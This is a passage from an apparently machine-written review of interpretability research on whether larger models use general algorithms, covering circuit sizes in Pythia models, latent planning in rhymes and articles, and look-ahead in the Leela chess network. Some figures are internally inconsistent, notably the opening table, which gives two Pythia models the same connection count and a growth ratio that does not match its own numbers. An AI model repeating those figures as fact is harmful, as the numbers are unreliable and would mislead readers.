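Tigges and colleagues also counted the attention heads and MLP layers in each circuit. Larger models had larger circuits in all four tasks, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, seem to find the opposite in a copying task, where the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and has to predict D. They kept removing connections between components as long as the model's output barely changed. The share of connections that remained fell from 30.9% in Pythia-70M to 2.8% in Pythia-1.4B.

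Multiplying the shares by the total number of connections gives the approximate size of each circuit:

| Model | Connections in the whole model | Share kept | Approximate number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 |

Each component can connect to almost every later one, so the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Between the smallest and largest models, the total number of possible connections grew about 61-fold while the circuit grew about 5.5-fold, so the circuit made up a much smaller share of the largest model.

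The figures in the table also follow model size only loosely. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but fewer layers and heads, so it has fewer connections, and a larger share of them remains. Pythia-1.4B has the same number of layers and heads as Pythia-410M, but its components are wider, which the count ignores. Its circuit is smaller, but the researchers also used a looser threshold for removing connections from it, and moving to the next threshold up or down changes a circuit's size by a factor of two or three.

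Neither figure measures how general a method is. One MLP layer counts as a single component whether it stores thousands of answers or performs one step of an exact procedure. A general algorithm may also need many connections, as column addition does if separate components handle each digit and carry. A method that uses a small share of the network could therefore be a compact algorithm or a few layers full of heuristics.

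### What a discovered circuit can show

A deeper problem with comparing circuits is that the same model can yield many different ones for the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits from each model, each from a fresh sample of the same kind of words. In Pythia-70M, 68% to 73% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, compared with only 21% to 27% in Pythia-1.4B. Yet a circuit from one sample worked about as well on another sample's test data as on its own.

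They also extracted separate circuits for rare and common words. As models grew, the share of a circuit's connections that appeared in every condition fell from 73.7% to 27.2%. This drop came mostly from how the method chose between interchangeable connections, so it is weak evidence that larger models use more separate rules for different kinds of words, which would be the reverse of a shift towards general methods. The researchers tested this by taking the connections found for only one group of words and adding them to the shared ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the additions helped the other groups 97% as much as their own, compared with 81% in Pythia-70M.

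To check that their tests could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. The tests distinguished the two rules, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the Pythia models use one copying procedure for both rare and common words. However, they didn't look for specialization within individual components.

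Li and Subramani add another reason for caution. They used two standard methods to find circuits of attention heads and MLP layers, and the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

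This problem most affects the component counts in the Pythia study. The model may need many of those components for any task, so a larger count needn't mean a more elaborate method for this one. The finding about John and Mary is more secure, because Tigges and colleagues tested what individual heads do and how each step affects the next.

The evidence for the arithmetic heuristics is also stronger, because it comes from single neurons. In Li and Subramani's experiments, switching off a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more, on average, than switching off another task's. Addition was partly distinct even among the larger components. Switching off those that belonged only to the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks.

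But neuron circuits varied greatly from one example to the next. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only 3.9% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 88.6% for the larger components. This variation alone is not evidence of heuristics. A bag of heuristics would produce it, because different sums use different rules, but neurons also varied on the task with two names, where attention heads follow a common procedure.

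Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2 1B through pretraining. The circuits for different examples of a task had the most in common within the first 32 billion tokens and less in common later. This is the opposite of what one might expect if longer training led the model to use a single method for each task. But the result is hard to interpret, because the model performed at around chance on these tasks for most of its training, and the Pythia results show that circuits can look less alike while doing the same job.

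## Do larger language models plan further ahead?

Researchers have mostly compared small and large models on tasks where the model only has to get the next token right. Tasks that require planning for a later token are a better place to look for a method that only large models have. A language model writes one token at a time, but some words depend on a word that comes after them. For example, "accountant" needs "an" before it, while "banker" needs "a". Latent planning means looking ahead in the model's internal activations without writing the plan in its text.

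### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. This suggests that it didn't write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. Each feature stands for one concept, and the researchers found them with a transcoder, an extra network that imitates a model's MLP layers using only a few active features at a time.

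When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also shaped the words before it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) gives further details of the experiment. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The experiment used a single model, so it couldn't show whether size mattered.

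### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They set two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that

1. causes the model to produce that word or concept later (forward planning), and
2. causes it to choose earlier words that fit (backward planning).

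The second condition excludes cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning only.

In Hanna and Ameisen's main task, a model reads a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to continue with "a" or "an". To choose "an", it needs to anticipate the word "accountant". Only 105 of the 458 descriptions call for "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore measured recall for each article, meaning how often the model chose that article when it was the correct one. Every model had a recall above 0.8 on "a". On "an", the two smallest models always failed, the 4B and 8B models did progressively better, and only the 14B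 model exceeded 0.8.

In a second task, a model reads that there were 5 dogs but 4 of them left, and has to continue "Now there" with "is 1". Small models gave the right number but the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb before it.

In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the end of the description, and they activated other features that promote "an". The probability of "an" fell when Hanna and Ameisen switched off the planning features in cases the models had got right, and it rose sharply when they multiplied those features by five in cases the models had got wrong. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention on the planning features had much effect where the right article was "a".

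Most of the influence of the "accountant" feature on "an" passes through the intermediate features for the article. The feature could also promote "an" directly, merely because the model represents the two words in similar ways. To test this, the researchers held all the other features fixed so that only the direct effect remained, and the interventions then had much weaker effects.

Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which had partly formed versions of the same mechanism. These models had many active planning features when they correctly chose "an" and far fewer when they failed. The two smallest models seldom had any, while the 14B model had many whether it succeeded or not. So as models grow from 4 to 14 billion parameters, they seem to activate the planned word more reliably, without switching to a new method.

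The size at which planning appears also depends on the task. Models with 8 billion parameters or more chose "is" perfectly in the dog problem, but no model's recall of the Spanish article "la" exceeded 0.6. Only the versions that developers had further trained to follow instructions reached high recall on "is", although the other versions could also do the subtraction.

### Rhyming without a long-range plan

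In these tasks, the planned word comes straight after the word that depends on it. Planning a couplet's rhyme means looking further ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. They gave the models 985 first lines, and the 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of planning when it began this line. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active. These directed attention back to the end of the first line, which supplied the "-ayed" sound in time for the last word.

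The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the first condition. To test the second, the researchers removed the last word from both the line written under this intervention and the line the model would normally have written, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had built its line to suit the new rhyme, it should have reached that rhyme more often from the line written under the intervention. It reached the rhyme about equally often from both, although the larger models did so slightly more often from the line written under the intervention.

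A few couplets involved a feature for one specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued simple children's stories. They checked whether the word appeared, whether the text stayed coherent up to that point, and whether the preceding words had changed to suit it. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs passed all three checks. The models seem to prepare for a short phrase only rarely.

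### Information that models store but do not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information that models represent at the line break with the information they use there. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word that a model would produce about eight tokens later, and measured how much more accurate a probe was at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, only the largest models had a clear gap.

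On this evidence alone, larger models plan more. But a line break can pick up information about the rhyme simply because the model attends to the preceding word there, whether or not anything later reads it. Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching on pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when they replaced every layer's activations at one position:

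| Model | Patching the first line's last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B substantially uses the rhyme information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect of patching the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33, while the effect of patching the last word before it dropped sharply around layer 30. They found that five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from that word to the line break. In Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B, patching the line break had almost no effect in any layer, although probes could detect the rhyme there.

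The rise in the middle column for Qwen3 is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because replacing every layer at the last word is nearly the same as changing the word itself. The test therefore mostly measures how well a model rhymes. The experiment also used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast at the line break is far too large for the small sample to explain.

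Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in prose between the information models store and the information they use. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, probes on the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when the researchers copied in the activations from another prompt, the model switched to that prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases. This may be because an opening like "A small, curious" can lead to a fox or almost any other animal, so the model can write it before selecting one.

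The smallest models don't seem to use the line break to plan the rhyme. Jacopin replaced all the activations there in Gemma 2 2B with those from a poem that differed only in its rhyme. The next line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that chance could explain. In another test on the same model, adding features for "around" at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but didn't change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies rather than a refutation, since the models tested had at most 2.6 billion parameters.

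### Why another study found planning in every model

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal, though weaker in small models. They used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations to change its output. To switch from one rhyme to another, they averaged the activations over 85 first lines with each rhyme, took the difference, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single token. For most models, the second line then used the new rhyme about as often as it normally used the original one.

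They also tested whether the earlier words in a line lead towards its rhyme. One model followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers deleted the first line and the word "trick", then had the model fill in the last word again. If the remaining words lead towards the rhyme, the model should return to it more often than chance would predict. All 23 models did, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original. Steering also changed which article a model used before a noun. Pushing a model from "elephant" towards "whale", for example, made it use "an" less and "a" more.

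Part of the disagreement with the other two studies comes from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues steered at whichever layer and position worked best, which for rhymes was usually the last word of the first line. Any model that can rhyme has to take the rhyme from that word, so steering there may do little more than make the first line seem to end differently. When they steered at the line break, the effect was strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This agrees with Ma and Rui's findings for the models that both studies tested.

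The tests of backward planning also set different standards. Maar and colleagues compared each line with chance, so even a slight tendency to lead towards the rhyme counts. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a line written for the new rhyme produces that rhyme more often than a line written for the old one, while still steering the model towards the new rhyme. That steering could hide a modest contribution from the line itself. A model can pass one of the article tests by shifting slightly from "an" to "a" under steering, but to pass the other it must choose the right article unaided. Small models may well have a weak tendency to plan that rarely determines what they write.

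Jacopin points out another problem with comparing models in the 23-model study. The same multiplier of 1.5 steers some models much more strongly than others, because the difference between the internal representations of two rhymes is about 29 times larger in Gemma 2 2B than in Llama 3.2 1B. Ranking models by how well steering works is therefore risky, but this problem doesn't undermine the finding that steering works within a given model.

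### What grows with size

Larger models rhyme better and represent a coming word more reliably, but there is much less evidence that they look further ahead. When Maar and colleagues steered models towards one exact word instead of a rhyme, the choice between "night" and "light" shifted by up to 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and up to 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The larger shift may be an effect of size, but the two models also belong to different generations. Use of the line break doesn't follow size, since Gemma 2 9B relies on it while Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B don't.

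*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) directly measures how many steps ahead a model can plan. In its task, several equally long paths lead out from a central point. The model sees the connections in random order, is told which endpoint to reach, and must name the first step towards it without writing anything out. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to do this for paths of up to three steps. Qwen3-32B, which is 20,000 times larger, and GPT-4o both reached five steps after training on the task. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven with only examples in its prompt. The large models could, however, handle many more paths at once.

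This ceiling depends more on what models learn in training than on what they can compute. Models trained only on six-step paths never did better than chance, but models trained on five-step paths could solve some paths of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long paths. In this task, suitable training examples increased planning depth more than an enormous increase in model size did.

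Models don't seem to follow a long internal plan when they write out their reasoning, either. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found early signals of the final answer in models' activations, but on almost all tasks these signals were less accurate than the answers the models gave without written reasoning.

Search requires comparing alternatives, and none of these experiments shows a model doing that. The closest evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, but the researchers did not show that it evaluated the lines each word would lead to. The path task doesn't require a comparison, because a model can start from the endpoint and follow the connections back. The attention patterns in the small transformer suggest that it does this.

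These results support the first two of the four claims in a narrow form. Some models represent a future word, and on some tasks that representation determines what they write. The results don't show that planning replaces heuristics. Switching off the planning features barely hurt performance when the right article was "a", which suggests that the models keep "write *a*" as a default and that the plan overrides it when "an" is needed.

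The studies also don't show one process that serves many tasks. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for most of the effect of rhyme steering, but those heads contributed little to question answering, where a different head mattered. Hanna and Ameisen describe the abilities they found as "piecemeal", with common tasks learned first. They suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan, because the training text supplies the correct next word, such as "an", even when the model fails to predict it. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan than a larger model trained only on text.

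## What has been found inside a chess network that plays without external search?

Most chess puzzles have one winning move and one best continuation, so researchers know which future moves a network should represent if it looks ahead. It is harder to say what a language model should be planning when it writes a couplet, because many endings are acceptable.

### A network that learned from a search

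Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes in a position, gives each legal move a probability, and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search is ordinary program code outside the network. It repeatedly plays out lines of moves from the current position, and at each step it follows the move with the highest value of

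Q + c × P × √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result in the search so far, P is the probability the network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. ΣN is the sum of N over all moves in the position, and c is a number that grows slowly. The search therefore starts with the moves the network gives the highest probability and tries others if those do badly. When the search ends, the program plays the move it tried most often.

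The counts are also used as training data. If a search makes 800 visits and 600 of them go to one move, the network learns to give that move a probability of 75%. Training therefore rewards the network for predicting, in a single forward pass, what a search found by examining many positions. The network could do this by learning a search of its own, or by learning which moves a search usually picks in each kind of position.

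Jenner and colleagues turned off the external search and studied only how the network chooses moves. The network they used is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, though Sandmann and colleagues give a figure of about 95 million for the same network. Each of the board's 64 squares has its own position in the network, as each token does in a language model. The network scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, so the researchers had reason to look for information about a future move on the squares that move involves.

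The network plays well without external search. Sandmann and colleagues entered it on the chess site Lichess, where it played only against other programs. By late October 2026 it had reached ratings between 2,099 and 2,306, depending on the speed of the game, which is far above most amateurs.

### Three signs of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move in a puzzle is the second one by the side that started. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, White's knight goes to g6, Black's pawn leaves the h-file to capture it, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 to give checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

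To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that spoiled the knight move. They then ran the network on the original board, copying in activations from the changed board one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, the largest effect came from h6, the square they had changed. In the middle layers, it came from h4, where the rook would land two moves later. In the late layers, it came from g6, where the network reads off the score for the knight move.

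The same sequence appeared on average across about 22,500 puzzles. The researchers measured each effect in log odds, the logarithm of a move's probability divided by the combined probability of all other moves. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most affected of the 61 squares other than the changed square and the targets of the first and third moves reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

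The second piece of evidence is an attention head in layer 12 that seems to carry information from the later move back to the earlier one. A head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which set how much information flows from one square to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in this head linked the third move's target square to the first move's, which in the example means h4 to g6. When the researchers set that weight to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect. The head can't be the whole mechanism, though, because in most puzzles removing the link lowered the log odds by less than 1.5.

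Other heads seem to help work out what a future move would achieve. In 78 of the network's 360 heads, the weights match how a knight, bishop or rook moves. The researchers took the heads for the piece that would stand on the third move's target square and blocked the information they carry from that square. This reduced the log odds of the first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect.

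The third piece of evidence is the probe that predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, against 15% on an untrained network. Its design copies the attention head. It gives every square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c

where h_y stands for the activations at y, h₁ for those at the first move's target square, and U, V and c are values fitted in training. The probe then picks the square with the highest score. It worked best on activations from layer 12.

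Patching and blocking show that the network also uses what it stores on that square. The opponent's reply, the second move, had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that suppressing it doesn't make the first move look worse. They can't fully describe how the network gets from the sacrifice to the mate.

### Puzzles that a weaker network misses

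These results describe a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and used a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, to remove those that simple patterns might solve. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10%, Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. About one puzzle in 40 met these conditions.

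The small network also helped choose the changed boards for patching. A program tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept changes that pushed Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly lowered the probability the small network gave it. Patching therefore tracks information that Leela uses and the small network doesn't, which is the information most likely to involve look-ahead.

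This filter favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually capturing the piece that just moved there. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17% of selected puzzles. In those, removing the layer-12 head's link between the two target squares had less effect than removing all of that head's other links. Some of what looks like general look-ahead may therefore be specific to sacrifices.

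### Longer lines and second choices

Cruz examined this dependence on puzzle type by sorting puzzles by which moves share a target square. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In a 123 puzzle, all three land on different squares. The layer-12 head mattered most in 112 puzzles, while no single head mattered much in 123 puzzles.

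The network also holds some information about later moves. In lines of seven moves, a probe predicted the third move's square more accurately than the fifth's, and the seventh's only slightly more accurately than in an untrained network. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in puzzles of type 11223, which typically contain two sacrifices in a row before the decisive move. It had almost no effect in puzzles of type 11233, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to.

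The layer-12 head seems to respond when a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures it there, and the next move lands elsewhere, whether this sequence comes early or late in a line. Cruz takes this as a sign of a mechanism that works at different distances into the future, rather than separate rules for the third and fifth moves. The head also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in longer lines without mate. It is not obvious why a general look-ahead procedure would depend on captures or checkmate in this way. Cruz says the study can't settle whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

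Cruz tested whether the network considers more than one line by collecting 609 puzzles with two good first moves. The network gave each of these moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. So the network represents later moves in both lines, and these representations affect which line it starts.

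This doesn't quite amount to comparing the lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so lowering support for one move automatically makes the others more likely. The same result would appear if each later move added support to its own first move and the output layer selected the larger total. In puzzles where both lines involved a sacrifice, the layer-12 head carried information back within each line, with no sign of exchange between them.

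### Separate support for rival moves

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation across a whole network. They studied BT4, a stronger Leela network that also has 15 layers but uses 1,024 values for each square instead of 768. They used transcoders to describe its MLP layers in terms of features, and a related kind of network to do the same for its attention.

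For each of the two moves that BT4 rated highest in a position, researchers took the 100 features whose removal changed the move's probability most. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. It averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of each move's 100, compared with 0.17% for random sets. The overlap fell to 1.63% when BT4 rated one move far above the other, and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move more than those for the other move.

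Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. Generating and evaluating candidates separately would be a large part of a search. But a bag of heuristics would look much the same, with some rules raising the score of one move and different rules raising the score of another. The output design also encourages this separation, since each move gets its score from its own pair of squares.

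Their tracing does show that single features can have a clear tactical meaning. In one position, White's queen could capture a pawn on h7 and give checkmate, because Black's rook didn't defend that square. One feature marked the squares the rook defended. When the researchers switched it on at h7, the probability of the queen move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. BT4's choice of move therefore depended partly on which squares the rook defended.

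In a mate-in-two position with the same key moves as the knight puzzle, features for a rook attack were active on h4 and fed into the representation of g6. This supports the look-ahead result with a different network and method, but the evidence comes from only one traced position.

### Look-ahead or long patterns?

In 2024, a critic of the look-ahead result argued that all of this evidence also fits a network that has learned patterns several moves long. Suppose a network has trained on many attacks in which a knight sacrifice opens the h-file for a rook. It could learn the whole combination as one pattern, which includes the rook being able to reach h4. Activations on h4 would then affect the choice of the knight move, and a probe could read the rook move from them, without the network calculating what happens after the capture.

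On this view, the two methods differ in how they generalize. A look-ahead algorithm can work out the consequences of an unusual position, while a network that relies on patterns needs many examples of each pattern to learn which details matter.

The critic tested this on composed chess problems, which differ from positions in ordinary games because people design their solutions to be hard to guess. Of 193,704 problems, 1,895 used the normal rules and had exactly one winning move and a solution that a chess program confirmed. Leela's network picked the right first move in slightly more than half of those 1,895.

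The network solved longer mates more often than short ones. If it had found its moves by calculating as far as the mate, the longer ones should have been harder. The critic suggested that composers of short problems rely more on a surprising first move, because they have fewer later moves to make interesting.

The network's estimates of its winning chances also suggest that it did not choose its moves by finding a forced mate, since a network that had found one should estimate a high chance of winning. Leela put White's winning chances at about 40% on mates where it chose the right first move, however long the mate was, and at about 30% on those it got wrong. When White was far behind in material, the average estimate fell to zero even in problems where Leela had chosen the right move.

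This is good evidence that Leela often picks the right move in composed problems without representing the win. It is weaker evidence about the selected Lichess puzzles. The look-ahead study's lead author replied that the composed problems were probably too hard for Leela, and that it often got the first move right because that move was a natural one to try. That study's filter was meant to exclude such cases. He predicted that the patching and blocking experiments would show smaller effects on the composed problems, and that Leela would often go wrong later in the line.

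The critic had considered the same kind of filter but expected the opposite complaint, that the test used only puzzles networks are bad at. Both points are fair. Removing easy puzzles makes look-ahead easier to find, but it also makes it impossible to tell how common look-ahead is.

The two sides disagreed less by the end. The lead author thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The critic accepted that the results would also fit a network that relies mostly on pattern recognition and sometimes on look-ahead. But the critic still believed that calculation could not explain a substantial part of Leela's success, while the lead author thought the problems were too unusual to rule this out.

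The critic's finding about long mates doesn't hold for puzzles from ordinary games. Lin and colleagues measured BT4's accuracy without search on Lichess puzzles and found that it fell steadily with depth:

| Puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mate in one | 99.6% |
| Mate in two | 97.0% |
| Mate in three | 89.0% |
| Mate in four | 77.6% |
| Mate in five | 70.7% |

A network with limited look-ahead would show this decline, but so would one that relies on patterns, if long patterns are rarer than short ones in its training games. Whether accuracy rises or falls with depth, that trend alone is therefore not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

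The critic also proposed training Leela further on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to reach checkmate. A network with a look-ahead procedure might adapt it quickly, while its patterns for attack and defence would be of little use. The lead author expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network, but mostly because of abilities closer to pattern recognition. Neither the critic nor the lead author thought the result would be easy to interpret.

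### Positions unlike the training games

Another way to test generalization is to keep some kinds of position out of training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained their own transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions to predict the move rated best by Stockfish, a strong chess program that uses search. They removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

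They then tested the network on these kinds of positions and on others that can't arise in a normal game. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The most extreme test used boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks against a lone king. The table shows how often the network's move was legal, how often it was Stockfish's first choice, and how often it was among Stockfish's top ten.

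| Positions | Legal | First choice | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
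| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network's knowledge of how pieces move carried over well. In the unusual puzzles, its only illegal moves were ones that moved a piece shielding its own king from attack. The quality of its moves is harder to judge. Matching Stockfish's first choice is easier in a puzzle, which has only one good move, than in an opening position, where several moves may be equally good. This probably explains why the network seldom made Stockfish's first choice in Chess960 starting positions but usually chose one of its top ten. A starting position also has few legal moves, so choosing one of the top ten there is little evidence of skill.

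In full games, which give a better measure, the network finished third of six against five weakened versions of Stockfish in standard chess, but fifth in Chess960. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last. Against people and programs on Lichess, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1,571) as in standard chess (1,550). Stockfish searches the same way in both games, but Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players, like the network, depend on familiar patterns and memorized openings, and so are weakened as much as the network is when the pieces start in a different order.

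This is roughly what the critic of the look-ahead result would expect from a network that relies mainly on learned patterns. But the researchers didn't examine the network's activations, so a look-ahead mechanism could have been present and made little difference. The network is also much weaker than Leela and was trained on another program's choices. The small drop in puzzles, from 70.5% to 67.7%, doesn't favour either explanation, since a familiar pattern may still apply with an extra queen elsewhere on the board.

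### Correct moves that the last layers override

Even when Leela looks ahead, the result may not decide its move. Sandmann and colleagues read out the network's preferred move after each layer by switching off the later layers and sending the activations to the normal output. In a tournament between the resulting players, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,117 after the twelfth, and then to 2,268 over the last three. But in 8,648 puzzles, the late layers replaced a winning move with a worse one.

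Of these puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network finally chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and found the same pattern of important squares. A probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, versus 90% in puzzles the network solved. The researchers also removed the link between the third and first moves in the layer-12 head, in puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still led just before the final layer. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of those puzzles, so at least some of the overridden solutions depended on look-ahead.

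The override happens late in the network. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final MLP layer must have displaced it. The researchers also measured how each layer's preferred moves would change features of the position, such as the safety of both kings. The moves preferred by early and middle layers tended to be attacking, while those preferred by later layers did more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

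Steering the network just before its final layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the overridden solutions. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same setting solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved. Random changes of the same size didn't produce this improvement. The researchers conclude that a learned preference for safe play is a main cause of the override.

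The steering result is slightly less specific than that conclusion suggests, because steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Chess puzzles reward bold moves, so steering towards attack will help with many of them whether or not the network had already worked out the answer. The evidence that look-ahead produced the overridden moves comes from the attention head experiments, and the steering result shows that a preference for safe moves can hide them.

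When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the overridden puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. The network would therefore have learned to play that move if such positions had come up in training. They probably never did, so a preference that works well in ordinary games carried over to positions where it fails. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network also estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move it chose. A program that compared the network's estimates after each of those two moves would nearly always have picked the right one.

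In terms of the four claims, look-ahead exists in Leela and determines some of its moves, but it hasn't replaced the heuristics. The researchers found overridden solutions in every Leela network they checked, including ones with fewer or narrower layers.

In one position where White's queen can give mate on h7, BT4 preferred a pawn capture, assigning it a probability of 35.8% against 28.8% for the mate. When Lin and colleagues removed White's pawn on g2, which doesn't affect the mate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that registers that pawn had almost the same effect. They think the pawn made White's defence look solid, which led BT4 towards a more cautious move. A procedure that checked each legal move for checkmate could not make this mistake, so BT4 must use some other method to find the 99.6% of mates in one that it gets right.

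## Do larger or longer-trained game networks look further ahead?

The look-ahead experiments on Leela examined finished networks, so they can't show whether larger or longer-trained networks look further ahead. Researchers know far more about playing strength, which they measure by having networks play one another. But a network can get stronger by looking further ahead or by judging the current position better, and researchers can't tell which from the game results.

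### How strength grows with size

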